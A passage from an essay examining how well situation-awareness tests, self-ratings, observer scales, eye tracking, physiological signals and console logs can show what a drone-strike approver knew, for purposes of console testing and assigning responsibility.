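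Even if the cadets answered from memory, the result would show little about how they used the information. The researchers worried at the outset that more information might overwhelm soldiers, and they had the cadets rate their workload. But they published no comparison of those ratings and did not compare how well the squads carried out the rescue. A military could likewise print the age of the image in large type on the approver's console and expect higher scores on that question. That would be an improvement, but the military would still have to find out whether approvers refuse more strikes when the image is old.

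### What a team knows together

Commanders rarely work alone, and several people may each know part of what matters. Endsley defines team awareness as the degree to which every member has the awareness that their own responsibilities require. Shared awareness is the degree to which members have the same awareness of what more than one of them needs to know. For example, an analyst and an approver both need to know whether the building is a clinic, but they don't both need to know how to request a new image.

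Saner, Bolstad and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring and Predicting Shared Situation Awareness in Teams*, tried to measure shared awareness in a training exercise at the US military's Joint Personnel Recovery Agency, which coordinates the rescue of missing or captured people. Seventeen trainees worked through five scenarios, such as a capsized fishing boat or an aircrew taken hostage. They worked in four rooms, one each for the Army, the Navy, Special Operations and a joint team that was supposed to keep track of everything. They changed rooms between scenarios.

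The researchers stopped each scenario three times and asked seven questions. The first was how many incidents the trainee knew of, and most of the others were about details of each incident, such as who was in charge, how many people were missing and how dangerous the area was. The staff who ran the exercise supplied the correct answers.

Saner and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring is too generous because it doesn't fully penalise people for reporting things that aren't there. If three incidents are under way and a trainee reports four, the count is off by a third, so the researchers multiply the trainee's score on the other questions by two-thirds. This correction lowered the average score from 0.27 to 0.21 out of 1. Nobody answered every question correctly at any of the fifteen stops.

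Most of the trainees were asked about things they may not have needed to know, so these low scores do not mean that they were bad at their jobs. The questions covered every incident in a scenario, up to twelve, while the trainees in three of the four rooms were supposed to concentrate on their own service's work. By Endsley's definition of team awareness, a tester would mark each person only on what their role required. Likewise, an approver shouldn't lose marks for not knowing the drone's fuel level if someone else is responsible for it.

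To compare two people, Saner and colleagues used this formula, where p₁ and p₂ are their scores on a question:

similarity = 1 − |p₁ − p₂| / (p₁ + p₂)

If an analyst scores 0.6 and an approver scores 0.2, their similarity is 1 − 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. The researchers averaged the results over the questions and corrected them for errors in the number of incidents. Shared awareness averaged 0.40, down from 0.60 before the correction.

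That is almost twice the average individual score, which would be impossible if shared awareness meant the facts that both people know. The formula compares how much two people got right, not which things. Suppose two incidents are under way, and each of two trainees knows the details of a different one. Both score 0.5, so their similarity is 1, although they know nothing in common. Saner and colleagues acknowledge that the formula cannot show who was more correct, and that it mixes how far two people agree with each other and how far they agree with the truth. It would be better to compare an analyst's and an approver's answers to each question directly.

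Jones and Endsley had earlier proposed a scheme that does this, with five possible outcomes. The table applies it to the question of how many independent sources identify the truck as military, where the correct answer is one.

| Analyst's answer | Approver's answer | Outcome | What may have happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | One | Shared and correct | The analyst's summary explained that both reports rest on the same call |
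| One | Two | Not shared | The analyst knew this and did not pass it on, or the approver missed it |
| Two | One | Not shared | The approver read the reports and noticed what the analyst had missed |
| Two | Two | Shared but wrong | Both made the same mistake, or the approver repeated the analyst's |
| Three | Two | Different and both wrong | Neither understood the evidence |

Saner and colleagues think that "shared but wrong" should not count as shared awareness. Such cases are still worth recording separately when assessing responsibility, because agreement between two people looks like confirmation. An investigator who learns that the analyst and the approver both believed there were two sources may be less inclined to blame either of them, even though only one of them may have formed a judgement.

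The researchers expected pairs of trainees with closer links to the joint team to have more shared awareness, because that team was supposed to collect and distribute information. They found this in the first scenario, but the opposite over the whole exercise. They suggest that trainees in the other rooms passed information directly to each other instead of through the joint team. The 136 pairs came from only seventeen trainees, each counted in sixteen pairs, so the evidence is weaker than 136 independent pairs would provide. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that knowledge follows the organisation chart. A military might route everything through a liaison officer and assume that this keeps the approver well informed, while the useful facts pass between analysts in a chat that the approver never sees.

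### Whether awareness belongs to a person or a system

Stanton, Salmon and other researchers object that a test of one person misses much of what a command team knows. On their theory of distributed situation awareness, awareness is spread across the whole system of people and machines. They interview the people involved and map what information they used, where it was and how it moved. Jamie Gorman, Nancy Cooke and Jennifer Winner treat team awareness as coordinated perception and action, which a list of facts in anyone's head doesn't capture. Salmon and colleagues add that freeze probes are especially hard to use with teams in real operations, because the situation changes unpredictably and the team may be spread over a large area.

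In the truck case, the map database might contain the clinic, the analyst might know that both reports rest on one call, and the drone crew might know that the image is nine minutes old. An approver who knew none of this would get three questions wrong, even though the system contained all three facts, because none of them had reached the approver. Someone who looked only at the approver's score might order more training, when the remedy is to switch the map layer on by default and require the analyst to state the source of each report.

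People who measure individual awareness can reply that different people have always needed to know different things, and that Endsley's definition of team awareness allows for this. Testers can write separate questions for each role and compare the answers on facts that several roles need. They can also freeze a dispersed team, at least in an exercise, since Saner and colleagues stopped work in four separate rooms at once fifteen times. Saner and colleagues also conclude that both knowledge and coordination matter to shared awareness, so a measure that ignored what individuals know would be incomplete too.

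The Brunel experiment also bears on this dispute. Salmon and colleagues had used their interview method in earlier studies to describe distributed awareness. In this experiment, its results had no significant relationship with how well the students did, whereas the freeze probe's did. They were surprised by this and suggest that the students weren't used to such interviews and that the questions needed work. But each student was the only human in the simulated command team, where a theory of distributed awareness has least to add.

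When designing a command centre, it may not matter much whether we say that a database "has" awareness or only stores data that someone could become aware of. But it matters for responsibility, because only people can be answerable. If the clinic was in the database and nobody looked, nobody knowingly struck a clinic. An investigator could still use the distributed account to find out who could have passed the fact on, and whether the console gave the approver a fair chance of seeing it. These findings could support Miller's case for holding an institution liable, but they could not replace evidence of what the approver knew.

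### Deciding with an AI adviser

None of the four studies shows that people with higher scores make better decisions. The Brunel experiment comes closest, but its outcome was the accuracy of a map. Strater and colleagues compared officers with different levels of experience, and Bew and colleagues compared equipment. Saner and colleagues say that research on teams has not yet established how shared awareness affects performance. None of the four studies involved software that recommends a decision.

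Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023), in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, studied decisions made with AI advice, but did not test soldiers or use SAGAT or SPAM. They recruited two groups of 90 people online to play a mission commander deciding whether to land a probe on Mars. Each participant made ten decisions with the help of a supposed AI, whose answers the researchers had scripted. For each decision, participants looked at six charts of the proposed landing, made an initial choice, saw whether the computer agreed, and then made a final choice.

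Before seeing the charts, some participants also received background information about satellite positions, dust storm locations and the angle of entry. Some of them only looked at it, while others had to answer multiple-choice questions, such as which satellite was closest to Mars. These questions resemble real-time probes, but the researchers used them to make participants pay attention, not to measure what they knew. The researchers measured "shared situation awareness" by how often a participant's initial decision matched the computer's. This measure is crude because two parties can reach the same decision for different reasons.

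For one of the groups, the computer was always right. Participants without background information typically agreed with it on 60 to 85 per cent of their initial decisions, while those with the information agreed on 80 to 95 per cent. After seeing the computer's advice, both kinds of participant agreed with it about 90 per cent of the time, because those who understood less had changed their minds to match it. The final decisions alone didn't show who had the information, just as the log of an approved strike doesn't show whether the approver understood it.

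For the other group, the computer was right only 60 per cent of the time and failed in particular weather conditions, which the researchers did not disclose. In this group, background information made participants less likely to go along with the computer when it was wrong, but the rate fell only towards 40 per cent, when ideally it would have been zero. The result calls for some caution because the researchers ran this analysis after finding no significant effect on agreement overall, but chance is unlikely to explain a difference this large. Participants with background information also reported more effort and mental demand.

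The participants were members of the public with a few minutes' training, no time limit and nobody's life at stake, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often an approver would accept bad advice. But participants gave their own answer before seeing the computer's, so the researchers could see who changed their mind because of it. A console that asked for the approver's own view of the truck before displaying the label would provide the same kind of evidence. The approver would need time to form a view, though, and with forty proposals waiting might enter anything to get to the next screen.

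### Relying on someone else's summary

Suppose the analyst's summary describes the building as a warehouse, and the approver reads it and consents. In a freeze, the approver will say that the building is not protected. If the analyst is right 95 per cent of the time and the approver always believes the analyst, the approver's answers will also be right 95 per cent of the time. The score will reflect the analyst's accuracy and reveal almost nothing about the approver.

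The tester can distinguish approvers who repeat the summary from those who check the evidence by putting mistakes in some of the summaries. Suppose four of twenty staged proposals have false summaries. An approver who always repeats the summary will get sixteen answers right, or 80 per cent. One who looks at the evidence each time and judges it correctly four times in five can also expect to score 80 per cent. On the four false summaries, however, the first will get none right and the second will usually get three or four. Someone who judges correctly four times in five would get all four wrong only about once in 600 such tests. This is how Srivastava and colleagues could tell whether participants had noticed that the computer was unreliable. However, approvers who come across several false summaries in a morning may become more suspicious than they would be on duty.

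An approver who fails such a test isn't necessarily at fault. On Miller's view, the approver may have been entitled to rely on the analyst, who then has to explain why they called the clinic a warehouse. When an approver relies on software instead of an analyst, the people who built, tested and bought it have to answer such questions. So does the approver, who ought to know how often the software's summaries are wrong and what they leave out.

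A test for approvers should therefore cover each important fact and its source. After "Is the building protected?", the tester could ask "Who or what determined that, and when?" An approver who answers that the analyst checked the map layer at 14:03 has a reason to rely on the answer, but one who can say only that it was in the summary does not know whether anybody checked. The tester would learn more by asking during the task, with the displays on and the line to the analyst open, because the tester could then see whether an approver who doesn't know calls to find out.

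## Ratings, eye tracking, brain signals and system logs

Nobody can stop a live engagement to question the approver, and asking questions while it runs would distract them from the decision. But a military could collect a lot of data without interrupting anyone. Approvers can rate their own awareness after a strike, and supervisors can rate it too. Sensors can track approvers' eye movements, brain activity and heart activity, and the console can log what it displayed and what they opened.

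Researchers have tried many measures of situation awareness. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), in the journal *Human Factors*, brings together systematic reviews from several fields and focuses on the measures' psychometric properties, such as reliability. Assessing responsibility for a strike at 14:07, though, requires knowing what a record shows about one person at that moment.

### How approvers rate themselves

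The best-known self-rating is the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), which the students in the Brunel experiment filled in. R. M. Taylor, one of the critics of recall tests, developed it with aircrew. In the full version, people rate ten aspects of a situation from 1 to 7. Three concern the demands on their attention, such as how complex the situation is, four concern how much attention they have available, and three concern how well they understand it. The tester adds up each group and combines the totals:

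SART score = understanding − (demand − supply)

Suppose the approver who never opened the map layer found the truck strike easy. They rate each demand item 2, each supply item 5 and each understanding item 6, for a score of 18 − (6 − 20) = 32. Another approver has found the clinic and begun to doubt the label. They also rate each supply item 5, but they rate each demand item 5 and each understanding item 4, for a score of 12 − (15 − 20) = 17. The approver who knows more scores much lower, mainly because the formula subtracts demand, and a situation often becomes more demanding once someone notices what is wrong with it.

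The US Army's Mission Awareness Rating Scale (MARS) measures workload separately from situation awareness. Four of its questions cover how well people could identify important cues, understand events, predict what would happen next and see how to achieve their goals, and the other four cover how much mental effort each of these took. Matthews and Beal (2002), in *Assessing Situation Awareness in Field Training Exercises*, tried it on sixteen cadets at the US Military Academy, eight leading platoons and eight leading squads. Each platoon attacked an enemy command post and then secured a village, where actors played civilians begging for food or medical help.

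The platoon leaders rated their awareness higher than the squad leaders did. Matthews and Beal treat this as support for the scale, since platoon leaders should have a broader view of the mission. But the platoon leaders had also had a year more training, and more senior people may simply be more confident. The cadets filled in the scale only after instructors had gone over the mission with them, so some may have been rating what they had just learned. Their ratings did not significantly predict the instructors' marks for performance, although with sixteen people the study could have detected only a strong relationship.

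Matthews and Beal acknowledge the basic problem that soldiers may not know what they are unaware of. They also say nobody has clearly established that MARS measures situation awareness, and that testers should use it alongside something like SAGAT to find out. When Salmon and colleagues compared SART with a measure of that kind, the two didn't agree.

A self-rating is better evidence of what approvers thought they knew than of what they knew. A console might ask, before each consent, how sure the approver is that no protected building is nearby. An approver who enters "unsure" and consents anyway leaves a record of a risk they noticed. Entering "certain" doesn't show whether a protected building was nearby. Investigators would also need to check whether the approver's answers ever varied, since a hurried approver may enter "certain" every time.

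### What an observer can see

Observer ratings don't depend on approvers' opinions of themselves. The Situation Awareness Behavioral Rating Scale (SABARS) lists 28 behaviours of a well-informed infantry leader, mostly gathering information and passing it on. An experienced soldier follows the leader through an exercise and rates each behaviour from very poor to very good. Matthews and Beal stress that the scale rates only actions that make good awareness more likely, not awareness itself.

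In the cadet exercise, officers and sergeants completed SABARS in about five minutes and found it easy to use. None of the 28 ratings differed significantly between platoon and squad leaders. The last item, an overall rating of the leader's awareness, correlated strongly with how well the leader worked with others (0.85) and with the leader's overall performance (0.71).

These correlations are less impressive than they look, because the same observer gave both marks, and an observer who thought a cadet was good would tend to mark everything high. Part of the mission was to find two enemy soldiers with hidden weapons who were mingling with the civilians in the village. Matthews and Beal did not compare the ratings with whether the leaders found these soldiers, which would have been a better test.

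For an approver, the list might include requesting a newer image, asking the analyst where a report came from, and switching on the map layer. Seeing the approver do none of these before consenting would give an observer good evidence of poor checking, but seeing them switch on the layer would not show whether they recognised the clinic. Observers also miss things, and they left many of the cadets' ratings blank. Much of an approver's work is reading, which looks the same whether or not the reader understands any of it.

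SABARS needs an experienced person to watch each leader throughout. A military could do this for occasional checks on duty but probably not for every shift. A supervisor who knew enough to judge the approver's checking could also serve as a second approver, which might protect the clinic better than a rating.

### Where the eyes went

An eye tracker uses small cameras to find where on the screen a person is looking. The eyes rest on one spot for a fraction of a second, a pause called a fixation, and then jump to another. If the tracker is accurate enough and the console records its own layout, a computer can match each fixation to the item displayed there. For the truck strike, the record might show that the approver looked at the image's age for 0.4 seconds at 14:05 and never looked at the building.

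Eye tracking comes close to recording Level 1, but people can look at something without perceiving it. In an experiment by Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe, 24 radiologists searched lung scans for small growths. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla into the last set of scans, and 20 radiologists did not report seeing it. Eye tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked straight at it. They were experts looking for something else, like an approver who checks a truck's outline without thinking about clinics.

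Comprehension is even harder to infer from gaze. An approver whose eyes move back and forth between the source lines of the two reports is probably comparing them. But the trace would look the same whether they concluded that both reports rest on the same call or saw two reference numbers and counted two sources. Gaze gives even less evidence of projection, because the truck's position in two minutes' time isn't on the screen.

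### Predicting awareness from the body

Researchers can also test whether physiological measurements predict how well a person would answer a freeze probe. Researchers at Purdue University and Ford wrote the systematic review *Physiological Measurements of Situation Awareness* to compare physiological measures with direct ones, because it was unclear which physiological measures respond to changes in awareness.

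Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025), in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, simultaneously recorded electrical activity in the brain (EEG), blood oxygen at the front of the brain, eye movements, heartbeats, breathing and sweating. (This is Tristan Endsley, not Mica Endsley, who developed SAGAT.) The 31 participants, aged 20 to 38, were mostly not pilots. Each spent 24 minutes on a NASA simulation in which they watched dials, took over from a failing autopilot, changed radio frequencies and moved fuel between tanks.

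The simulation stopped twelve times at unpredictable moments. Each time, the screen went blank and participants answered eighteen yes-or-no questions from a bank of 91, six for each level of situation awareness. They earned money for correct answers. The researchers adjusted the scores for question difficulty and averaged each score with those from the stops before and after it, which left 300 scores to predict.

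To test the predictions, they split the data into five parts, built a model on four parts, used it to predict the fifth, and repeated this until they had predicted every part. They report the accuracy as Q²:

Q² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average score)

A Q² of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means that the model did no better than predicting the average score every time.

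| Signals used | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six sensors in one model | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| All six sensors, with a model for each and the predictions combined | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Eye tracking alone | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| EEG alone | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Eye tracking and EEG, with the predictions combined | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.48 |

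The researchers also shuffled the scores fifty times, pairing each set of signals with a score from a different stop, and built new models. None of these did as well as the models built on the real data, so the signals contain some information about awareness, but the predictions are weak. If a military used a model with a Q² of 0.41 to flag the quarter of approvers with the lowest predicted awareness, only a little over half of those flagged would actually be in the lowest quarter, assuming scores follow a normal curve.

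The model might do worse with people whose data it hadn't been trained on. Every participant had scores in all five parts of the data, so the model always had other data from the person whose score it was predicting. People differ in pupil size and skill at the task, so the predictions may have been accurate partly because the signals identified the person. Neighbouring scores also shared some answers because of the averaging. The shuffled comparison doesn't rule out either problem, since shuffling would break these links too. While building the models, the researchers rejected any that did much worse when they left out one participant at a time. This gives some protection, but the figures in the table don't show how well a model would predict a new person's scores.

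Even a more accurate model would predict the wrong thing for an investigator, because it estimates how many questions a person would get right, not which ones. A high estimate, like a high overall SAGAT score, can therefore hide a mistake about the clinic. One model predicted total awareness using breathing rate, pupil size and the regularity of eye movements, and breathing rate does not show what a person believes about a clinic. Because of the averaging, the prediction also covers about six minutes, so it could not show what the approver knew when pressing the button.

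Signals like these may mostly reflect effort, alertness or strain. Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, had people operate unmanned vehicles on an inspection task and found that awareness fell by about 20 per cent as workload rose. A racing heart might therefore be weak evidence that an approver was losing awareness, but an approver can also be busy and well informed, or calm because they have missed the clinic.

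Smith and colleagues intend their predictions for automated systems that detect when an operator's awareness is slipping and respond, for example by adding alerts. A false alarm in such a system might briefly distract the operator, but the same error in a trial could deprive someone of their liberty. Even for adaptive systems, Smith and colleagues say that the predictions may not yet be useful. The EEG sensors took longest to apply and are easily disturbed by movement, so they are easier to use with approvers, who usually sit still at a workstation, than with infantry officers.

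### What the console displayed

An interface log records what the console displayed, what the approver opened or closed, and when. It requires no electrodes, and the console already records the consent at 14:07. A useful log would also include the time each image was taken, the label and the version of the software that produced it, which layers were on, and whether one window covered another. A log of clicks alone would be misleading, because an approver who clicks nothing may already have everything open.

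A complete log lets an investigator work out how much awareness was attainable, in Pew's sense, from that console at that moment. For the truck strike, the log might show that the image on screen was nine minutes old, that its age was visible in the corner, that the protected-buildings layer was off, and that the approver opened one of the two reports for three seconds and never opened the other. That approver could have known the image's age but could not have learned from the reports that both rest on the same call.

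A record of how long a field was on the screen is evidence of access, a precondition of Level 1. Logs provide more evidence of the higher levels when they record something the approver did with the information. If the approver typed "is that a clinic?" to the analyst at 14:05, they had at least thought of the possibility. If they requested a new image seconds after the old one passed the nine-minute mark, they had probably noticed its age. Investigators should look for such acts first, because they are better evidence of understanding than display time.

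Logged times can also rule out proper verification. Suppose the proposal appeared at 14:06:48 and the approver consented 12 seconds later, at 14:07:00. By the earlier estimate, checking all six facts takes 42 seconds. The approver may already have known most of the facts from watching the same street for an hour, and an investigator should check this. If they didn't, they cannot have verified the target properly, and someone should ask who designed a job that gave them so little time.

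### Why the records are better at showing ignorance

An approver usually has to see the image's age to know it, but seeing it is not enough. A record that they never looked is therefore strong evidence that they didn't know the age, while a record that they looked is weak evidence that they did.

The difference between looking at information and knowing it can be large, as an invented example shows. Suppose a military tests 100 approvers with an eye tracker running, then freezes the screen and asks how old the image is. Of the 60 who know, 57 had looked at the field showing the image's age and 3 had heard it from an analyst. Of the 40 who don't know, 24 had looked at the field without taking it in and 16 had never looked.

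| | Knew the age | Did not know | Share who knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked at the field | 57 | 24 | 70 per cent |
| Did not look | 3 | 16 | 16 per cent |
| All approvers | 60 | 40 | 60 per cent |

Before checking the eye-tracking trace, an investigator would put the chance that an approver knew the image's age at 60 per cent. Learning that the approver looked at the age field raises the estimate to 70 per cent, and learning that they didn't lowers it to 16 per cent. With an interface log, the two possible findings differ even more in how far they move the estimate. If nearly every console displays the image's age, confirming that this one did barely changes the estimate, but if the field was hidden, the approver almost certainly didn't know the age unless someone told them.

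A missing record is good evidence that an approver did not read something only if the recording is reliable. Even in a laboratory with researchers present, Smith and colleagues lost one participant's eye-tracking and EEG data through a mistake and part of another's eye-tracking data through a storage problem. A gap like that could make an approver who read everything look as if they had read nothing. Approvers also learn things by telephone, from the person at the next desk, or from the previous shift, and neither eye tracking nor screen logs record this.

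A log showing that the map layer was off, like a low probe score, can help the approver against a charge that requires knowledge but harm them in a case of neglect. These records will do little to help a prosecutor prove knowledge, unless the approver did something that makes sense only if the approver knew.

### What recording does to approvers

Approvers would soon learn what the records show, and some would change their behavior. An approver who fears a criminal charge has a reason to leave the map layer closed if opening it creates evidence of knowledge. One who fears a disciplinary hearing has a reason to open it every time, but only glance at it, if leaving it closed creates evidence of neglect. Neither habit protects the clinic, and although a military can remove this incentive by switching the layer on by default, it can't do that for everything an approver might need to look up.

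Recording could also lead approvers to check more carefully, since they would know that someone will review their decisions. A log is often the best defence for an approver who had too little time or a badly designed screen. Without one, the official account may be only that the approver made a mistake, which leaves them in Elish's crumple zone. But a log will protect approvers only if they can obtain it. The military that set the pace and bought the console would normally hold the records, and could release the part showing that the approver missed a field while withholding the part showing forty proposals in the queue.

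Sensors on the body are more intrusive. Heart and brain recordings may contain information about illness, medication, stress or lack of sleep, even if nobody meant to collect it. Smith and colleagues expect models to improve if researchers add data on people's sleep, training and experience, and perhaps fit a model to each individual. An approver's employer would then keep a detailed profile of their body, built up over many shifts, that might be used as evidence against them. An approver whose data suggested exhaustion at 14:07 might be blamed for working while unfit, even if a commander had ordered the extra shift.

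Civil aviation has found a partial compromise. American airlines can analyse routine flight data to find risky habits before they cause accidents. Under the FAA's rules for approved programmes, the agency does not use those data in enforcement against the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. This protection encourages people to cooperate. The same rule is harder to defend for strikes, because the people harmed are outside the organisation, and a promise not to use the records could mean that nobody is ever held accountable to them.

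A military could treat each kind of record according to what it can prove. Interface logs record what the console displayed as well as what the person did, cost little and are useful to either side, so there is a strong case for keeping them for every engagement and giving investigators and the approver equal access. Gaze traces would help show whether approvers in general notice the image's age, and a military could collect them in exercises, or on duty without names attached. The case for using brain and heart signals against a named approver is very weak, since at best they predict a general level of awareness and cannot show whether the person knew about the clinic.

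## What tests before deployment can establish

Before a military issues a console, it can test whether approvers notice clinics by staging strike proposals and questioning the people who will use it. High scores are good evidence for the manufacturer's claim that the console lets approvers know the critical facts. They are weaker evidence for a supervisor's claim that a particular approver, who did well, can know those facts under test conditions, and weak evidence that this approver will know them in a real engagement six months later.

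### What a group shows about a console

Suppose sixty approvers each see the truck proposal once, at a realistic pace, and the tester freezes the screen just before they decide. Fifty-one of them (85 per cent) know that the building is a clinic. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 73 to 93 per cent, so most approvers like these would probably know about the clinic in that scene. One person's lapse or lucky guess changes the result by less than two percentage points.

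This doesn't yet show that the console caused the result, because the approvers may have had unusually good training. Green and colleagues recommend comparing operators on a new system with operators on the one it replaces. If the tester randomly assigns approvers to the two consoles, and 51 out of 60 know about the clinic with the new console but only 33 out of 60 with the old one, training is unlikely to explain the gap. Freeze probes work best in comparisons like this, and the sensitivity figures for SAGAT and SPAM describe how often each method detects such gaps.

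But a test of sixty approvers on one truck covers only one scene. The clinic in that scene might have had a red cross on its roof, while the next one is on the second floor of an apartment block. To draw conclusions about clinics in general, the tester needs many approvers and many scenes, including some that the console's designers didn't think of. The result also applies only to one version of the software and one pace of work. If the military later doubles the number of proposals per hour, it needs to test approvers again at that pace.

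### What ten answers show about one approver

An approver who answers nine out of ten queries correctly seems to know such facts about 90 per cent of the time. Ten answers can't show that with any precision. Let p be the approver's true rate, meaning the share of queries they would get right if the test went on for ever. The lower end of the 95 per cent interval is the rate at which nine or ten correct answers would come up only 2.5 per cent of the time:

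10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰ = 0.025, which gives p = 0.555

The upper end is the rate at which nine or fewer would come up only 2.5 per cent of the time:

1 − p¹⁰ = 0.025, which gives p = 0.9975

So the approver might know these facts a little more than half the time or nearly always.

A military might instead decide that an approver must know one critical fact, such as whether a building is protected, at least 90 per cent of the time, and want 95 per cent confidence of that. Someone whose true rate is exactly 90 per cent would answer 28 questions in a row correctly with a probability of 0.9²⁸, or 5.2 per cent, and 29 in a row with a probability of 0.9²⁹, or 4.7 per cent. The test therefore requires 29 correct answers in a row to keep the chance of passing a substandard approver below 5 per cent. If the approver misses one, the tester must extend the test to 46 questions, with no further misses.

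If each answer requires a fresh fifteen-minute session, testing one approver on one fact with 29 questions takes more than seven hours. A good approver could also easily fail. Someone who knows the fact 95 per cent of the time, well above the standard, would answer all 29 questions correctly only 23 per cent of the time.

Both calculations assume that the approver has the same chance of being right every time, that the answers are independent, and that a correct answer means the approver knew. These assumptions would hold only roughly in a real test. People learn during a test and get tired, so their chance of being right can change. With a yes-or-no question, someone who knows the answer 90 per cent of the time and guesses the rest will be right about 95 per cent of the time, so the tester has to show a success rate of 95 per cent, which takes 59 correct answers in a row instead of 29. The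 tester also can't stage only clinics, because an approver who always answers "protected" would then get a perfect score.

What a test can show also depends on who answers. Twenty-nine approvers who each answer once can show that approvers in general usually know, but they provide little evidence about any one of them. If one approver gives all 29 answers, the test shows nothing about colleagues. A tester might try to save time by giving ten approvers three scenes each, for thirty answers. If answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.5, the thirty carry about as much information as fifteen independent answers. Even with no misses, they would support a claim of only about 82 per cent.

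A building's status is only one of the six facts. If lapses are independent, an approver who knows each fact 90 per cent of the time knows all six at once only 53 per cent of the time.

### Whether the same approver would score the same again

The calculations treat each answer as free of measurement error, but researchers have rarely studied how reliable the answers are. Fourteen systematic reviews of situation awareness measures, together covering more than 470 studies, contain very little on the reliability of probes. One team of reviewers looked for evidence of reliability in five studies of SAGAT and found it in two. That evidence was favourable, but the reviewers rated its quality as low. None of the fourteen reviews reported reliability evidence for variants of SAGAT or for real-time probes such as SPAM.

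The main figures in those reviews come from a study of nursing students, in which Cronbach's alpha for SAGAT ranged from 0.37 to 0.72. Alpha measures how far people who do well on some questions in a test also do well on the others. Researchers often want at least 0.7. If scores in a group have a standard deviation of 15 points, the margin of error around one approver's score is about 15 points either way when alpha is 0.72 and about 23 points when it is 0.37. With the wider margin, an approver who scored 70 might have a true score anywhere from 47 to 93.

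A low alpha may not count against SAGAT, because its questions can test different kinds of knowledge. Someone who is good at locating trucks need not be good at recognizing a clinic. A low alpha would then be a reason not to add the answers into one score, but it wouldn't make the individual answers any worse. I expect this explains some of the low figures, but a military that wants to certify a person still needs to know how consistent that person is on each critical fact. That means testing the same people again on another day, as Fracker did with his screen-based combat task, where the best correlation between days was 0.49.

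### From the test to a later engagement

Fracker's correlation of 0.49 between one day's scores and the next suggests that a good score quickly loses predictive value. Someone who scores 20 points above average today should be expected to score about 10 points above average tomorrow, in the same room and on the same task. An engagement six months later will differ from the test in ways that probably matter more than a day's gap. The approver may be in the eleventh hour of a shift, the software may have changed, and an enemy may be trying to mislead both the approver and the software.

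Rare situations weaken a test's predictions the most. Suppose an approver knows a building's status 95 per cent of the time in scenes like those in the test, and half the time in scenes unlike them. If one engagement in five is unfamiliar, the approver will know the status 86 per cent of the time overall, but more than two-thirds of the lapses will come from scenes that the test left out.

The prediction might be checked indirectly, because if people with high scores also perform better, the scores must reflect something that carries over into action. Bakdash and colleagues, who criticized Endsley's meta-analysis for relying on significant results, published a meta-analysis in 2022 that averaged the size of the relationship instead. They combined 678 effects from 77 papers and found a mean correlation of 0.26 between situation awareness and performance. Squaring the correlation gives the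 share of the variation in performance that goes with variation in awareness, which is about 7 per cent. If both follow a normal curve, someone with above-average awareness has about a 58 per cent chance of above-average performance, compared with 50 per cent if the two were unrelated.

Bakdash and colleagues put the plausible range for the correlation between awareness scores and performance at −0.15 to 0.60. The average of so many results can't be that uncertain, so most of the width must come from real differences between tasks, measures and groups of people. Awareness scores may be a useful guide to performance in some settings and no guide at all in others, and a military that has not studied its own approvers doesn't know which is true of them.

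Endsley reads the research more favourably and concludes that SAGAT predicts performance well. Part of the disagreement comes from the filtering that Bakdash and colleagues criticised, which makes a modest relationship look strong. A study needs about 115 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.26, so smaller studies will often miss it.

The average correlation of 0.26 may also understate how well a good probe predicts performance. The average covers different kinds of measure, including SART, a self-rating questionnaire that, according to Green and colleagues, predicts mission performance significantly but weakly. Measurement noise also lowers correlations. If the awareness scores had a reliability of 0.49 and the performance scores 0.7, an observed correlation of 0.26 would imply an underlying one of about 0.44. Endsley's model also doesn't predict a tight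 link between awareness and performance.

Those are good defences of the theory, but they give less support to anyone who wants to use a score against a person, because anyone who appeals to noise accepts that individual scores are noisy. A weak link with performance doesn't show that probes fail to measure knowledge, since an approver can know about the clinic and consent anyway. It does remove one way of checking the probes. Green and colleagues note that researchers usually validate a measure of situation awareness by comparing it with performance or with other query measures, and if performance is a poor check, they are left mostly comparing queries with queries.

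A test can support a statement such as "approvers like this one, in scenes like these, usually know". That is a probability, and whether it can count for or against a named person after an incident depends on what other evidence survives.

### Who sets the pass mark

How strict a 90 per cent standard is depends on how often the approver encounters protected buildings such as clinics. For an approver who handles forty proposals a shift, with one building in fifty protected, the table shows how often they would decide on a strike beside a protected building without knowing it. It also shows what it would take to establish with 95 per cent confidence that they meet each standard.

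| Fact known at least | Correct answers needed, no misses | Answers needed, one miss allowed | Unaware of a protected building about once every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent of the time | 14 | 22 | 6 shifts |
| 90 per cent of the time | 29 | 46 | 12 or 13 shifts |
| 95 per cent of the time | 59 | 93 | 25 shifts |
| 99 per cent of the time | 299 | 473 | 125 shifts |

At 90 per cent, a team of a dozen approvers would make about one such decision per day if each worked one shift. Statistics cannot determine whether that is acceptable, because it depends on what else could prevent the strike after approval, on the consequences of delay, and on how much people care about those in the clinic.

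Somebody also has to decide whether a console passes when the evidence is inconclusive. Nine correct answers out of ten are enough if it passes unless the evidence shows that approvers fall short of 90 per cent, but nowhere near enough if the evidence must show that they reach 90 per cent. A military in a hurry will find the more lenient rule attractive.

Comparing a new console only with the old one can also hide a low standard. In the example above, 55 per cent of approvers knew about the clinic with the old console and 85 per cent with the new one. A rise from 25 to 55 per cent would be just as large, and the new console would pass a test that required only an improvement, although nearly half the approvers still wouldn't know about the clinic.

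The office that buys the console wants to field it, and the commander who will receive it may want it even more, so neither is well placed to set the pass mark alone. Military lawyers know what the duty to verify involves and testers know what is achievable at a console, but each may lack the other's knowledge. It would make sense for all of them to agree on a mark for each critical fact, and write down their reasons, before anyone sees the results. The mark also matters for the approver, because once a console has passed, the institution can argue that nine in ten approvers notice the clinic, so the one who didn't has no excuse. A lenient test makes it easier for the institution to argue this.

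### What American testers measure

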